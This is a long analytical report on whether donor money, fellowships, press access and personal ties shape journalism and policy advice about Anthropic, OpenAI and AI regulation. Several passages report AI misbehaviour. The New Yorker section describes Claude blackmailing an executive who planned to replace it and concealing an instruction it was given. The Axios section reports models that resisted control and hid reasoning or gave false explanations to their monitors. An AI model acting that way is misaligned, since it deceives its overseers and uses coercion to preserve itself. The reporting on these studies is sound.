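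As at Tarbell, the funder influences the subject by choosing the reporter. In its call for an earlier group, Omidyar Network said it would give priority to reporters whose beats overlapped with its own interests, such as how people take part in designing technology. The 2026 residents were to cover subjects including gig workers, schools, the Pentagon's relationship with Silicon Valley and technology companies' influence on policy. Past residents listed in Omidyar Network's *Reporters in Residence Program* include Brian Merchant and Edward Ongweso Jr., both well-known critics of the technology industry, which makes it less likely that Omidyar was trying to buy friendly coverage of AI companies.

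Jasmine Sun, who writes a newsletter about AI and Silicon Valley culture, was one of the nine. Omidyar said she would examine the communities, values and subcultures behind the AI industry. On 17 November 2026 *The New York Times* announced that it had hired her to write a weekly AI newsletter for its opinion section and help with technology editorials. The next day, when Anthropic set the share price for its listing, the *Times* published an essay by Sun based on a year of conversations with Anthropic employees. It discussed their beliefs about AI safety and whether the company could keep to its mission after the listing.

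The essay did not mention that an Anthropic shareholder had paid Sun earlier in the year. ZeroHedge, a combative financial website, reported the omission, and on 29 November 凤凰网 summarised its article. ZeroHedge also noted that Sun had received money from Tarbell. Crosson replied that Tarbell had paid for a different article, an August report on data centres, and that the report had disclosed the funding. Omidyar said that its residents had complete editorial autonomy. ZeroHedge's article included no response from the *Times*.

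No one has reported that Omidyar suggested the essay's subject, saw a draft, asked for changes or otherwise interfered with it. 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) itself says there is no direct evidence that any investor interfered.

The *Times* should still have disclosed the residency, even though it had ended about four months earlier and Sun arguably owed Omidyar nothing. If she really did spend a year talking to Anthropic's employees, some of that reporting must have happened during the six months when Omidyar was paying her. What those employees believe is also close to the subject Omidyar had announced for her. And the essay was about whether Anthropic's mission would survive the stock market, a question on which Omidyar had taken a public position when it bought its shares. Readers might have wanted to know about the residency even if every sentence of the essay was fair.

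The size of the stake adds little to the case. Even the unconfirmed figure of $55 million would be less than 3% of the $1.94 billion that Omidyar says it has committed. There is also little reason to think that one opinion essay could move Anthropic's share price.

The money probably mattered more by giving Sun time. A freelancer who receives $50,000 can spend months talking to people at one company without selling an article every week. The residency may therefore have made the essay better informed, or made it possible at all, and it may have helped her get the attention of the *Times*. Funders influence public debate a good deal by deciding which freelancers can afford to do this kind of reporting, and a promise of editorial control doesn't change that.

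Knowing whether Sun's treatment of Anthropic changed after January 2026 would be more useful. She was already publishing her newsletter by then, so a researcher could compare what she wrote about Anthropic and OpenAI before and after the residency began. Neither ZeroHedge nor 凤凰网 is reported to have found such a change, and the accusation rests on the payment and the missing disclosure.

### The Guardian's series on work

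*The Guardian* had a similar problem with Omidyar nine months earlier. In February 2026 it launched "Reworked", a series about how AI is changing jobs, in partnership with Omidyar Network. The series did not at first mention that Omidyar owned shares in Anthropic. *The Guardian* later added a note saying that Omidyar had announced the purchase in 2024, and that a strict firewall separated the newspaper's revenue sources from its reporters' and editors' decisions. The note did not give the size of the stake.

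This account comes from the Daily Caller News Foundation's *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar*, a hostile article by a conservative outlet. It contains at least one clear mistake, dating Omidyar Network's founding to 2024, about 20 years too late. But it quotes the disclosure and prints a reply from *The Guardian*, which said the series was "fully and completely editorially independent from its funding sources". Omidyar referred the outlet to its public guidance on funding journalism.

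The conflict was milder than in Sun's case, because the series was about work and not about Anthropic. A funder that cared mainly about its shares in an AI company would also be unlikely to pay for stories about AI taking people's jobs. But the newspaper regularly covers Anthropic and has also hosted a Tarbell fellow. Someone who reads only its news stories about Anthropic won't see a note attached to the series.

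NBC and *The Guardian* both added their disclosures after publication. The most likely explanation is that nobody at either newsroom had looked into its funder's donors or investments. Editors would have had to know that Omidyar bought shares from a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange two years earlier, or read through Tarbell's list of donors. Newsrooms could avoid most late disclosures by asking funders for a list of relevant investments and major donors before accepting the money.

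### OpenAI also pays newsrooms

Anthropic's rivals have given money to journalism more directly. OpenAI has distributed $25 million in cash to American newsrooms in the last few years, according to *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026). That is about as much as Tarbell has raised from all its donors. Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism and says its grants are a large multiple of those from Microsoft and Google. He noted in October 2026 that Anthropic had not made similar grants. Tofel discloses in the article that he has done consulting work for two of the organisations that pass on OpenAI's money.

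Most of what is known about this money concerns how newsrooms use AI, rather than how they report on it. In 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft each committed $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in software credits to a programme run by the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news. Nieman Lab (2024) reported that the programme would fund an AI fellow for two years at each of several news organisations, including *The Philadelphia Inquirer* and *The Seattle Times*. The fellows help the newsrooms adopt AI and are not assigned to investigate OpenAI, which local newspapers rarely investigate.

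Still, a newspaper that receives cash from OpenAI has a more direct conflict of interest than one whose fellow is paid by a nonprofit whose donor once invested in Anthropic. Anyone who distrusts coverage of Anthropic because of the fellowship should be at least as worried about OpenAI's cash. That cash also makes it harder to compare how a newspaper treats the two companies. If it covers OpenAI as gently as it covers Anthropic, it may be fair, or the two sets of donors may have had the same effect.

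### Ten funded stories

The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. It did not say how many articles it had read or how many were on each topic, and it did not compare them with articles by other technology reporters. Its examples included chatbots and eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating, leaks of private data and data centres' energy use. Most technology desks cover all of these topics without donor money, and several are bad publicity for every company that sells a chatbot, including Anthropic.

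The Examiner also noted that Open Philanthropy had given $1 million to The Argument, a magazine that later ran the headline "We need to be able to sue AI companies". That headline is hard to read as a favour to Anthropic, and it roughly matches David Sacks's recommendation that product liability should discipline the labs. Another critical article, Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, attacks Tarbell over the cost of each story, but the cost doesn't show whether the stories were fair.

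Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of funded and unfunded coverage of Anthropic and its rivals. The table lists a very small sample of ten stories that Tarbell, its critics or the press have individually identified as the work of Tarbell's fellows, grantees or staff. The stories are classified by their titles and published descriptions.

| Story | Outlet or writer | Main subject |
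|---|---|---|
| "AI weapons for Westminster?" | Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Politico | Anduril, a defence company |
| "Power Hungry" | MIT Technology Review | AI's use of energy |
| How to evaluate the safety of AI models | Le Monde | Safety testing |
| OpenAI's legal threats to nonprofits | NBC News | OpenAI |
| AI and research efficiency at a Chinese company | South China Morning Post | Benefits of AI |
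| Flattering chatbots and mental health | South China Morning Post | Harms of AI |
| Data centres | Jasmine Sun | Data centres |
| Anthropic's draft AI bill | Transformer | Anthropic |
| Anthropic employees' plans to give away billions | Transformer | Anthropic |
| A call for Nvidia's chief executive to resign | Transformer | Nvidia, a chipmaker |

Three of the ten articles are mainly about a leading AI lab, and none of them protects Anthropic. The one about OpenAI was critical, and so was Hashim's article on Anthropic's draft bill. The other, on donations by Anthropic's employees, drew attention to the ties to effective altruism that the company's leaders had played down.

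That is only mildly reassuring, because the ten stories are not typical of the hundreds that Tarbell's journalists must have written. Tarbell chose some because it was proud of them, and critics singled out others because they disliked them. Both articles about Anthropic come from Tarbell's own publication, and none comes from a fellow in an outside newsroom. The sample is also far too small to detect a moderate bias, since that would require roughly 170 separate lapses at each lab.

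The Tarbell fellowship would be a good place to do the study properly, because fellows work from September to May alongside reporters whom Tarbell does not pay, under the same editors. For each major model release or broken promise during the fellowship, a researcher could compare the fellow's article with a colleague's, much as Xu compared reporters covering the same takeover. She would need to pool articles from many newsrooms over several years, because a single newsroom rarely publishes two articles about the same release. She could also check articles the fellows wrote before they joined to see whether any difference was already there.

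## Do exclusive access and personal relationships soften reporting?

Omidyar funded some of Jasmine Sun's time, but a reporter covering Anthropic also needs to talk to people there. The company controls much of that access, including who visits its offices, who interviews its chief executive and who tries a new model before the public can.

### What a lab can offer

An office visit lets a reporter meet people she would not have known to ask for and watch them work, but the company still chooses what she sees. Gideon Lewis-Kraus, who spent months reporting on Anthropic for *The New Yorker*, recalled in Fresh Air's *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026) that the company allowed outsiders on only two floors and gave him "very gracious and gentle and firm PR minders". The people he met included Josh Batson, a mathematician who studies what happens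 inside Claude. Batson had already explained Anthropic's research on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* in 2024, and is presumably good at it. But if a press office keeps sending reporters to its best explainers, readers will rarely hear from an employee who thinks the research is going badly.

An interview with a senior person gives readers the reasoning behind a decision, and a good interviewer can challenge it. But she also has to think about getting the next interview, which may make her friendlier. Vox's Future Perfect, which published Kelsey Piper's story about OpenAI's exit agreements, introduced an interview with Amanda Askell by suggesting that if Claude had a mother, it would be Askell. On Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast that mocks credulous coverage of AI, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna read that line out with some discomfort. They also read out Future Perfect's disclosure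 that the main donor to one of its funders was an early investor in Anthropic.

Companies can also offer information early. Under an embargo, a reporter gets a document or a briefing in advance and agrees not to publish before a set time. The extra time can improve coverage of long documents. In August 2026 Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models, relying on a 186-page report of its own that was too long to read properly on the day it came out. But an embargo may also prevent the reporter from showing the document to an independent expert.

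Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) disclosed that OpenAI had told Axios first about its decision to slow the release of its Astra model. Axios contrasted this with Anthropic's report and called it "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public. The contrast may well have been fair, but OpenAI had chosen which outlet would hear first, and in this case the early information helped OpenAI, Anthropic's rival.

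Early access to a model is better for checking claims, because reporters can try the model themselves. But the company can withdraw that access. In 2024 OpenAI, citing safety, withdrew the early access to a voice assistant that it had given Casey Newton, one of *Hard Fork*'s hosts. Most reporters also can't tell from a few days' use whether a model can hack into a bank.

Reporters who feel the kind of obligation that Dyck and Zingales described should feel it towards OpenAI's managers as much as Anthropic's.

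### Kevin Roose's visit in 2023

Kevin Roose, *Hard Fork*'s other host, visited Anthropic in 2023 as a technology columnist for *The New York Times*. He found many of the staff he spoke to preoccupied with the harm AI might do. He wrote that "dread was a dominant theme" of the conversations, in a passage that Willison, a programmer with a widely read blog, reposted that July. Roose compared himself to a food writer at a fashionable new restaurant whose cooks would talk only about food poisoning.

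Reports that employees dreaded the product were less awkward for Anthropic than they would be for most companies, because Anthropic presented the danger of AI as its reason for existing, and frightened employees made it look sincere. Employees who worry about that danger may well work carefully, but outsiders would still want an independent inspection, which interviews with employees can't replace.

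Roose seems to have been right at least that employees really felt this way. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon added that this was "not a marketing stunt", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Having just quit in protest, Coxon had little reason to make the company look good. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon.

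Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their wording for the press but express fear in private. Fortune (2026) reported a similar remark, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true, official interviews have made the companies' leaders sound calmer than they are. People who think the labs promote doom to reporters as advertising would expect the leaders to sound more worried in interviews than they are.

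Much of Roose's career has since depended on access. His book *The AGI Chronicles* draws on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to his website. He needed interviews at all three companies, so that need gave him no obvious reason to prefer Anthropic.

### The New Yorker profile

Lewis-Kraus's profile, "What Is Claude? Anthropic Doesn't Know, Either", appeared in February 2026. Much of it came from employees, including Batson and the neuroscientist Jack Lindsey. An engineer told him that in six months he had gone from writing all of his code himself to writing none of it.

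Batson showed him an experiment that few outsiders could have seen. Batson told Claude to keep steering the conversation towards bananas and never admit that it had been told to. Claude brought up bananas when asked about quantum mechanics and dodged the question when asked why, which looked like lying. Batson then used an internal tool to examine Claude's associations and found some with playful performance, suggesting that Claude was treating the exchange as a game.

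Readers learned something from this about how researchers study these models. But Batson had designed the test, run the tool and offered the milder interpretation himself. Lewis-Kraus could report that interpretation accurately, but he could not say whether another researcher would have read the results the same way.

He did include an outside critic. Anthropic had tested Claude by putting it in charge of email at an imaginary company, where it learned that an executive was about to replace it and was also having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Sceptics said it had merely recognised a clichéd thriller plot and played along. A pseudonymous critic set out to prove this by making the scenario more realistic, and found that Claude blackmailed the executive just as often. This independent check supported Anthropic's concern, but it was also bad publicity for a product that companies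 use to read their email.

The profile contained plenty of other embarrassing material. Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's cafeteria and sold tungsten cubes far below their market price. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. But these stories are about Claude, and they came from experiments that Anthropic ran or took part in. Lewis-Kraus said people should be "applauding Anthropic" for publishing the blackmail results, since they could hurt its sales. That is a fair point, and it also shows that a company can be open about its product's faults while a reporter learns much less about the company's faults.

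The less comfortable subjects in the *Fresh Air* interview came from outside Lewis-Kraus's own reporting. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the American military used Claude in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, and Lewis-Kraus thought this might have surprised Anthropic. The interviewer also asked about the $1.5 billion that Anthropic had agreed to pay authors whose books it had used. He said he hadn't spent much time discussing copyright with the staff, partly because the subject didn't bother him much, although the settlement covered his own book. That left a gap in his reporting, but the reasons he gave had nothing to do with pleasing the company.

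He called the employees he had met "people of great probity and integrity". He also reported that almost all of them thought the industry was moving too fast, and that some openly told him it should perhaps stop.

Live in the Future, a little-known website, praised the writing but complained that Lewis-Kraus had buried the most alarming findings under 6,000 words of anecdotes about vending machines and tungsten cubes. Readers who stopped early would have come away thinking of Claude as a comic shopkeeper. But the writer of a 10,000-word article has to keep people reading, and he might have opened with a funny story about any company's chatbot. Calling the emphasis deference would require a comparable profile of OpenAI in which he put the frightening material first.

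### Were the April claims about Mythos Preview accurate?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said that it showed "a leap" in finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, to help them secure their software. Most people who discussed the model in interviews or in print that month could not try it and had to decide how far to believe Anthropic.

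Some believed it readily. In CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, analysts at a Washington think tank wrote as plain fact that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws "in every major operating system and web browser". They went on to mention similar announcements by other AI companies, so this may be how they treat all of them. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that came out of effective altruism, posted an explanatory video within days. When critics called it alarmist, its podcast host Rob Wiblin questioned how much their benchmarks captured, but admitted to being "50/50" on whether people had overstated the model's abilities, in Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

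Outside critics were also heard. The AI sceptic Gary Marcus quoted someone who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and objected that nobody outside could evaluate the model (Marcus, *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*).

The British government's AI Security Institute could evaluate the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described it as "a step up" over earlier models, with a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, stressed instead that the institute could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Both descriptions were accurate, but a reader's impression would have depended heavily on which one the reporter put first.

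Epoch AI, a research group, published the fullest check, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), about nine weeks after the announcement. It combined about 15 cybersecurity tests, mostly of exploitation, into a single index and plotted models on it over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). The intervals overlap, so the size of Anthropic's lead was uncertain, but Epoch had no doubt that the jump was real.

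This also explained why some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models. Some of the early results came from a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview. On other tests, both models had scored close to the maximum, so those tests could not measure the difference between them.

The claim about finding flaws was harder to confirm. Epoch found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May. This rise is weaker evidence for Mythos Preview than it looks, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. People who suddenly spend that much on looking for flaws would probably find many more with an older model too.

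Several companies in the programme praised the model. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, compared it to an elite security researcher. These companies had received early access from Anthropic, so they had some of the same reasons to be polite that a reporter has. The lead maintainer of curl, heavily audited software that many other programs rely on, was much less impressed. Mythos Preview had found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

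A reporter who repeated both of Anthropic's claims in April was right about exploitation but went further than the evidence supported on finding flaws. A reporter who dismissed the whole announcement as hype made a bigger mistake. Anthropic's wording distinguished the two claims, so anyone could have separated them on the first day, which would have prevented much of the confusion. Failing to separate them was careless, but it would count as deference only if the same reporter had been more careful with OpenAI's claims about GPT-5.5.

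### Casey Newton's disclosure

Newton also writes Platformer, a newsletter about the technology industry, and lives with his partner, who works at Anthropic. He says in Platformer's *Ethics policy* that his partner became a software engineer there in January 2025, that his partner found the job independently, and that Anthropic did not know about the relationship when his partner applied. The couple got engaged in February 2026 and share household expenses but otherwise keep their finances separate.

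Newton set himself several rules. His partner will not share confidential information with him or act as a source. He owns no individual shares in any company, and he refuses advertising and consulting work from the companies he covers. He emails the disclosure to every new subscriber, links to it in every edition, and puts the link at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry. Including columns that never mention Anthropic is sensible, because a harsh column about OpenAI could help Anthropic too.

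He kept covering the company. Transformer's ban on covering a spouse's employer is easier to follow at a publication with several AI reporters than at a newsletter built around one writer, who could hardly cover AI in 2026 without covering Anthropic. Newton also doesn't say in the policy, as updated that February, whether his fiancé owns Anthropic shares. Technology companies commonly pay engineers partly in shares, and Anthropic is now listed, so readers might reasonably want to know.

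Newton wrote these rules for a newsletter, and they carried over only partly to *Machine Gods*, the podcast he and Roose launched with NPR in October 2026. The second sentence of *What was Hard Fork?* (Newton, 2026), his September column about the new show, was "My fiancé works at Anthropic." *Introducing Machine Gods* (Newton and Roose, 2026), the essay that launched the podcast a month later, opened without that line. Newton may not have counted the essay as a column on the AI industry because it was about how journalists should cover AI, though a strict reader of his rule probably would have.

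On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, NPR's *All Things Considered* ran a segment on the company's early days. According to the summary of *Machine Gods* (Roose and Newton, 2026), fewer than 200 workers in a cramped office then "obsessed over AI safety and viewed business as an afterthought". This is close to how Anthropic would like its origins remembered, though it could also begin a critical story about what changed. The summary mentions neither Newton's fiancé nor the podcast's grant from the Tarbell Center. The hosts may have disclosed both on air, but people who read only the summary would not have learned of either.

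Critics had complained about the pair's coverage well before this. Max Long, a listener who had learned a lot from the show's interviews with people like Dario Amodei, wrote in *Why I stopped listening to Hard Fork* that it had come to resemble "AI corporate marketing". He thought the hosts were too close to their subject. In July 2025 they played recorded messages from critics, including the technology journalist Brian Merchant, and answered them. Long felt that they used the segment to defend their approach and then mostly ignored the criticism in later episodes.

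The hosts replied more fully when they launched *Machine Gods*. According to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), they promised "AI realism" and argued that the debate had swung between sceptics and accelerationists who both had interests of their own. They said they would take lab employees' warnings seriously but had "always resisted being doomer journalists". This answers the complaint that they believe the industry's predictions too easily, but it doesn't address the difficulty of depending on executives as guests. NPR (2026) had advertised the show as giving audiences access to "the leaders actively shaping the future of technology".

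Long's complaint was also about the AI industry in general. He did not accuse the hosts of going easier on Anthropic than on OpenAI. Newton has reported things that OpenAI would have preferred to keep quiet. In February 2026 he revealed that the company had dismantled its mission alignment team, as Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) noted, and the second episode of *Machine Gods* featured two safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired. Both stories hurt Anthropic's main competitor, but they were good enough that any technology reporter would have wanted them.

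Newton was writing about both companies before January 2025, so researchers could use the date in his disclosure to compare his coverage before and after, as they could with Sun's newsletter. The relationship is a good reason to make that comparison, but it doesn't show whether his coverage changed.

Public radio gave a much less flattering account of Anthropic. In June 2026, On the Media's *How Anthropic Became Holier Than Thou* treated the company's "ethical AI company" image as a marketing campaign. Merchant discussed on the program Anthropic's success in presenting itself that way.

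### When employees talk without the company

Four days after the *Machine Gods* segment, Axios published a very different story about Anthropic, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described growing alarm and said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest models could be safely released. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or given false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

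Mills could not have written the story without contacts at the labs. Reporters usually build such contacts over years, by spending time with the same people and earning their trust. This is much of what critics mean when they say journalists are too close to Anthropic. Here that closeness led to a story that must have been unwelcome at the company in the first week after its shares began trading.

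Lewis-Kraus had heard some of the same worries nine months earlier, with Anthropic's permission. He came away feeling that "everybody really does trust each other" at Anthropic, and that the staff mainly feared competitors with worse values. By contrast, several of the employees who spoke to Axios thought their own executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would choose profits over safety.

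The models had become much more powerful in the meantime, which could account for part of this change. But the change is also what one would expect from the two kinds of access. An employee with a press officer nearby can safely say that the industry is moving too fast, because the chief executive says so too. Calling the chief executive out of touch is much riskier, and employees will usually do it only anonymously.

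This makes unauthorised sources better for learning about a company's conduct, but they have weaknesses too. Readers can't judge the motives of people they can't identify. Mills did not say how many sources came from each company, so readers can't tell which lab's employees were more worried. A report that a company's models are too powerful to release may also frighten some investors and impress others, which matters if the sources own shares.

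Insiders also tend to agree about the basic danger, even in private. A reporter who relies on them will hear fierce arguments about how to handle the risk, but may hear much less from people who think it is small.

Both companies replied to Axios. OpenAI's reply took up one sentence, in which a spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's reply was longer and mostly quoted directly. It began "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and mentioned that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Anthropic more likely got more space because it sent a longer statement than because Axios favoured it.

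Official access is still useful for a story like this because it lets a reporter ask executives about what employees say in private. If Coxon is right that executives tone down their fears for the press, a reporter with an interview could ask one of them whether the company's strongest model is under control, and print the answer next to what the staff say.

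## Have donor-funded fellows and analysts steered policy towards the labs?

Staff in Congress and federal agencies help write the rules that AI labs have to follow. A nonprofit that began with money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) pays the salaries of some of the staff who work on AI. Open Philanthropy's main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy has also funded much of the AI research at the think tanks that advise Washington.

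### How an outside body can pay for government staff

Less than 1% of people who earn doctorates in AI go into government, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page of advice for donors. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal offices borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. The specialist usually stays on the home organisation's payroll. The government sometimes reimburses the organisation, but when it doesn't, a donor may be paying for someone who helps to make federal policy. Nonprofits can also pay fellows in congressional offices, as Lazzaro (2023) explained in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

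The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places specialists in AI and biotechnology in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Its executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, worked at OpenAI as a contractor for a few months and then helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He has said that there were very few programmes for technical people who wanted to move into policy.

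The Horizon Institute for Public Service selects its fellows through written questions, interviews and short paid work tests. Zwetsloot described the rest of the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows get about 10 weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how policymaking works and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to possible hosts, and if a fellow and an office choose each other, Horizon pays for a placement of one or two years. The office gets a full-time expert without spending its own salary budget.

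Horizon's junior fellows earn a base salary of $78,000, fellows $130,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Zwetsloot said in 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000, that Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. By early 2026 Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*.

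Open Philanthropy gave almost $3 million for the first group in 2022. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile drawn from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million (39%) of this. Another 46% came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which don't have to name the donors whose money they pass on. Outsiders can't check whether some of that money also came from Moskovitz and Tuna, so their share could be higher than 39%.

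Horizon says it refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policies. Open Philanthropy could easily meet that condition, because it wanted more people in government who understood AI and could reasonably expect many of them to take its concerns seriously without being asked.

### Politico's findings and the conflict-of-interest objection

Most of the public argument about Horizon goes back to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Horizon also had current or former fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland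 Security and State and on two of the most important congressional committees for AI.

Politico also reported that Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI governance and policy, was one of the four members of Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest in the company. His dual role was still awkward, because a researcher who wanted an Open Philanthropy grant to study AI policy was in effect applying to one of Anthropic's directors.

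Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected to the fellowship itself. He argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft legislation that might benefit the funder's backers. He called the arrangement the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That goes too far, because a foundation was paying the fellows and no lab had sent them. But his rule doesn't depend on that description. Conflict-of-interest rules exist partly so that nobody has to judge whether a particular person is sincere.

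Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Politico had found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document that seemed to contradict him. It said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

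The document does not show that Horizon rejected sceptics, though they would have had less reason to apply. The wording no longer appears on Horizon's fellowship page, but an effective altruism website listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, so Horizon still recruits partly from the same community as Tarbell does.

Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has also taken fellows, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation. This suggests that the fellows are not a disciplined bloc, though nobody has counted how many hold which views.

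Other technology money has reached government staff in similar ways. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) notes that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid people working in the White House science office while Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies. Not all donors with AI investments want stricter rules. Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) reports that the Searchlight Institute, a think tank that has pushed Democrats towards lighter AI regulation, had an undisclosed board that included a donor with a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia.

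Horizon and Open Philanthropy both defended the fellowship by pointing to older programmes that fund technology fellows in Congress, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. These precedents are reasonable but not fully independent, because Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the association, according to Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*.

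Stretton's rule would be very hard to apply. Almost anyone willing to pay for an AI fellow has opinions about AI policy, so a strict version would stop AI fellows from working on AI. A version limited to companies in which the funder's donors have invested would still cover nearly every bill about the most advanced models. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked instead for full disclosure of where the fellows come from. Disclosure is easier to apply, though the jar experiments suggest it may not be enough. The government could avoid the problem by hiring its own experts, and Zwetsloot agrees. He told Politico he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary.

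### What the fellows worked on

A fellow doesn't vote and usually works under senior aides, but can still affect a bill by choosing which options a senator considers. Suppose a senator asks for options on AI, and the fellow's memo offers licences for the largest models, mandatory safety tests and a reporting requirement. The senator freely chooses the third, but a labour economist might have given her three different options.

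Some fellows did work unrelated to the labs. One helped run a free COVID test and mask programme at the health department. A fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that subsidised American chipmaking, and the committee later hired the fellow full-time.

Export controls are the best-documented overlap between the fellows' work and their funders' interests. Many effective altruists support limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. According to Horizon's profiles, one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee worked in support of export controls, and another at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security researched them. Both received offers to stay in government.

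The Washington Examiner also cites Senator Jim Banks, a Republican whose office hosted a fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. The overlap suggests the fellow may have had some influence, but Banks might have wanted such a law anyway. National security hawks support chip export controls for their own reasons, and his office had also worked with Elizabeth Warren's on letters about Nvidia's business in China.

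### Anthropic and the funded analysts disagreed about licensing

Licensing was among the most disputed ideas in AI policy in 2023, and several analysts at organisations with Open Philanthropy money supported it. That April, Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at the think tank RAND, circulated a detailed proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesperson said this was because the proposal was not final, and Alstott said it was not a RAND report. RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy that month for research on the risks of advanced AI, and $10 million for biosecurity in May.

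RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in *The Washington Post*. In September 2023 he became one of the first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. RAND said it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts of interest and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, also supported licensing. One of Open Philanthropy's grants to that think tank, in 2020, was specifically for his work.

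Anthropic did not want licensing. Its co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". OpenAI did want it, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to license companies developing advanced AI. OpenAI also had ties to Open Philanthropy, which gave it $30 million in 2017, and Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. So if the analysts were acting for a lab, it was more likely OpenAI. But nobody has produced evidence that either lab asked them for anything, and people who feared catastrophe had their own reason to want licences.

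Critics could answer that licensing would have helped Anthropic whatever Clark said about it. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench the existing leaders because only some companies could cope with it. But Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, wrote that rules for the most powerful models would help smaller developers of less dangerous systems by imposing costs on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

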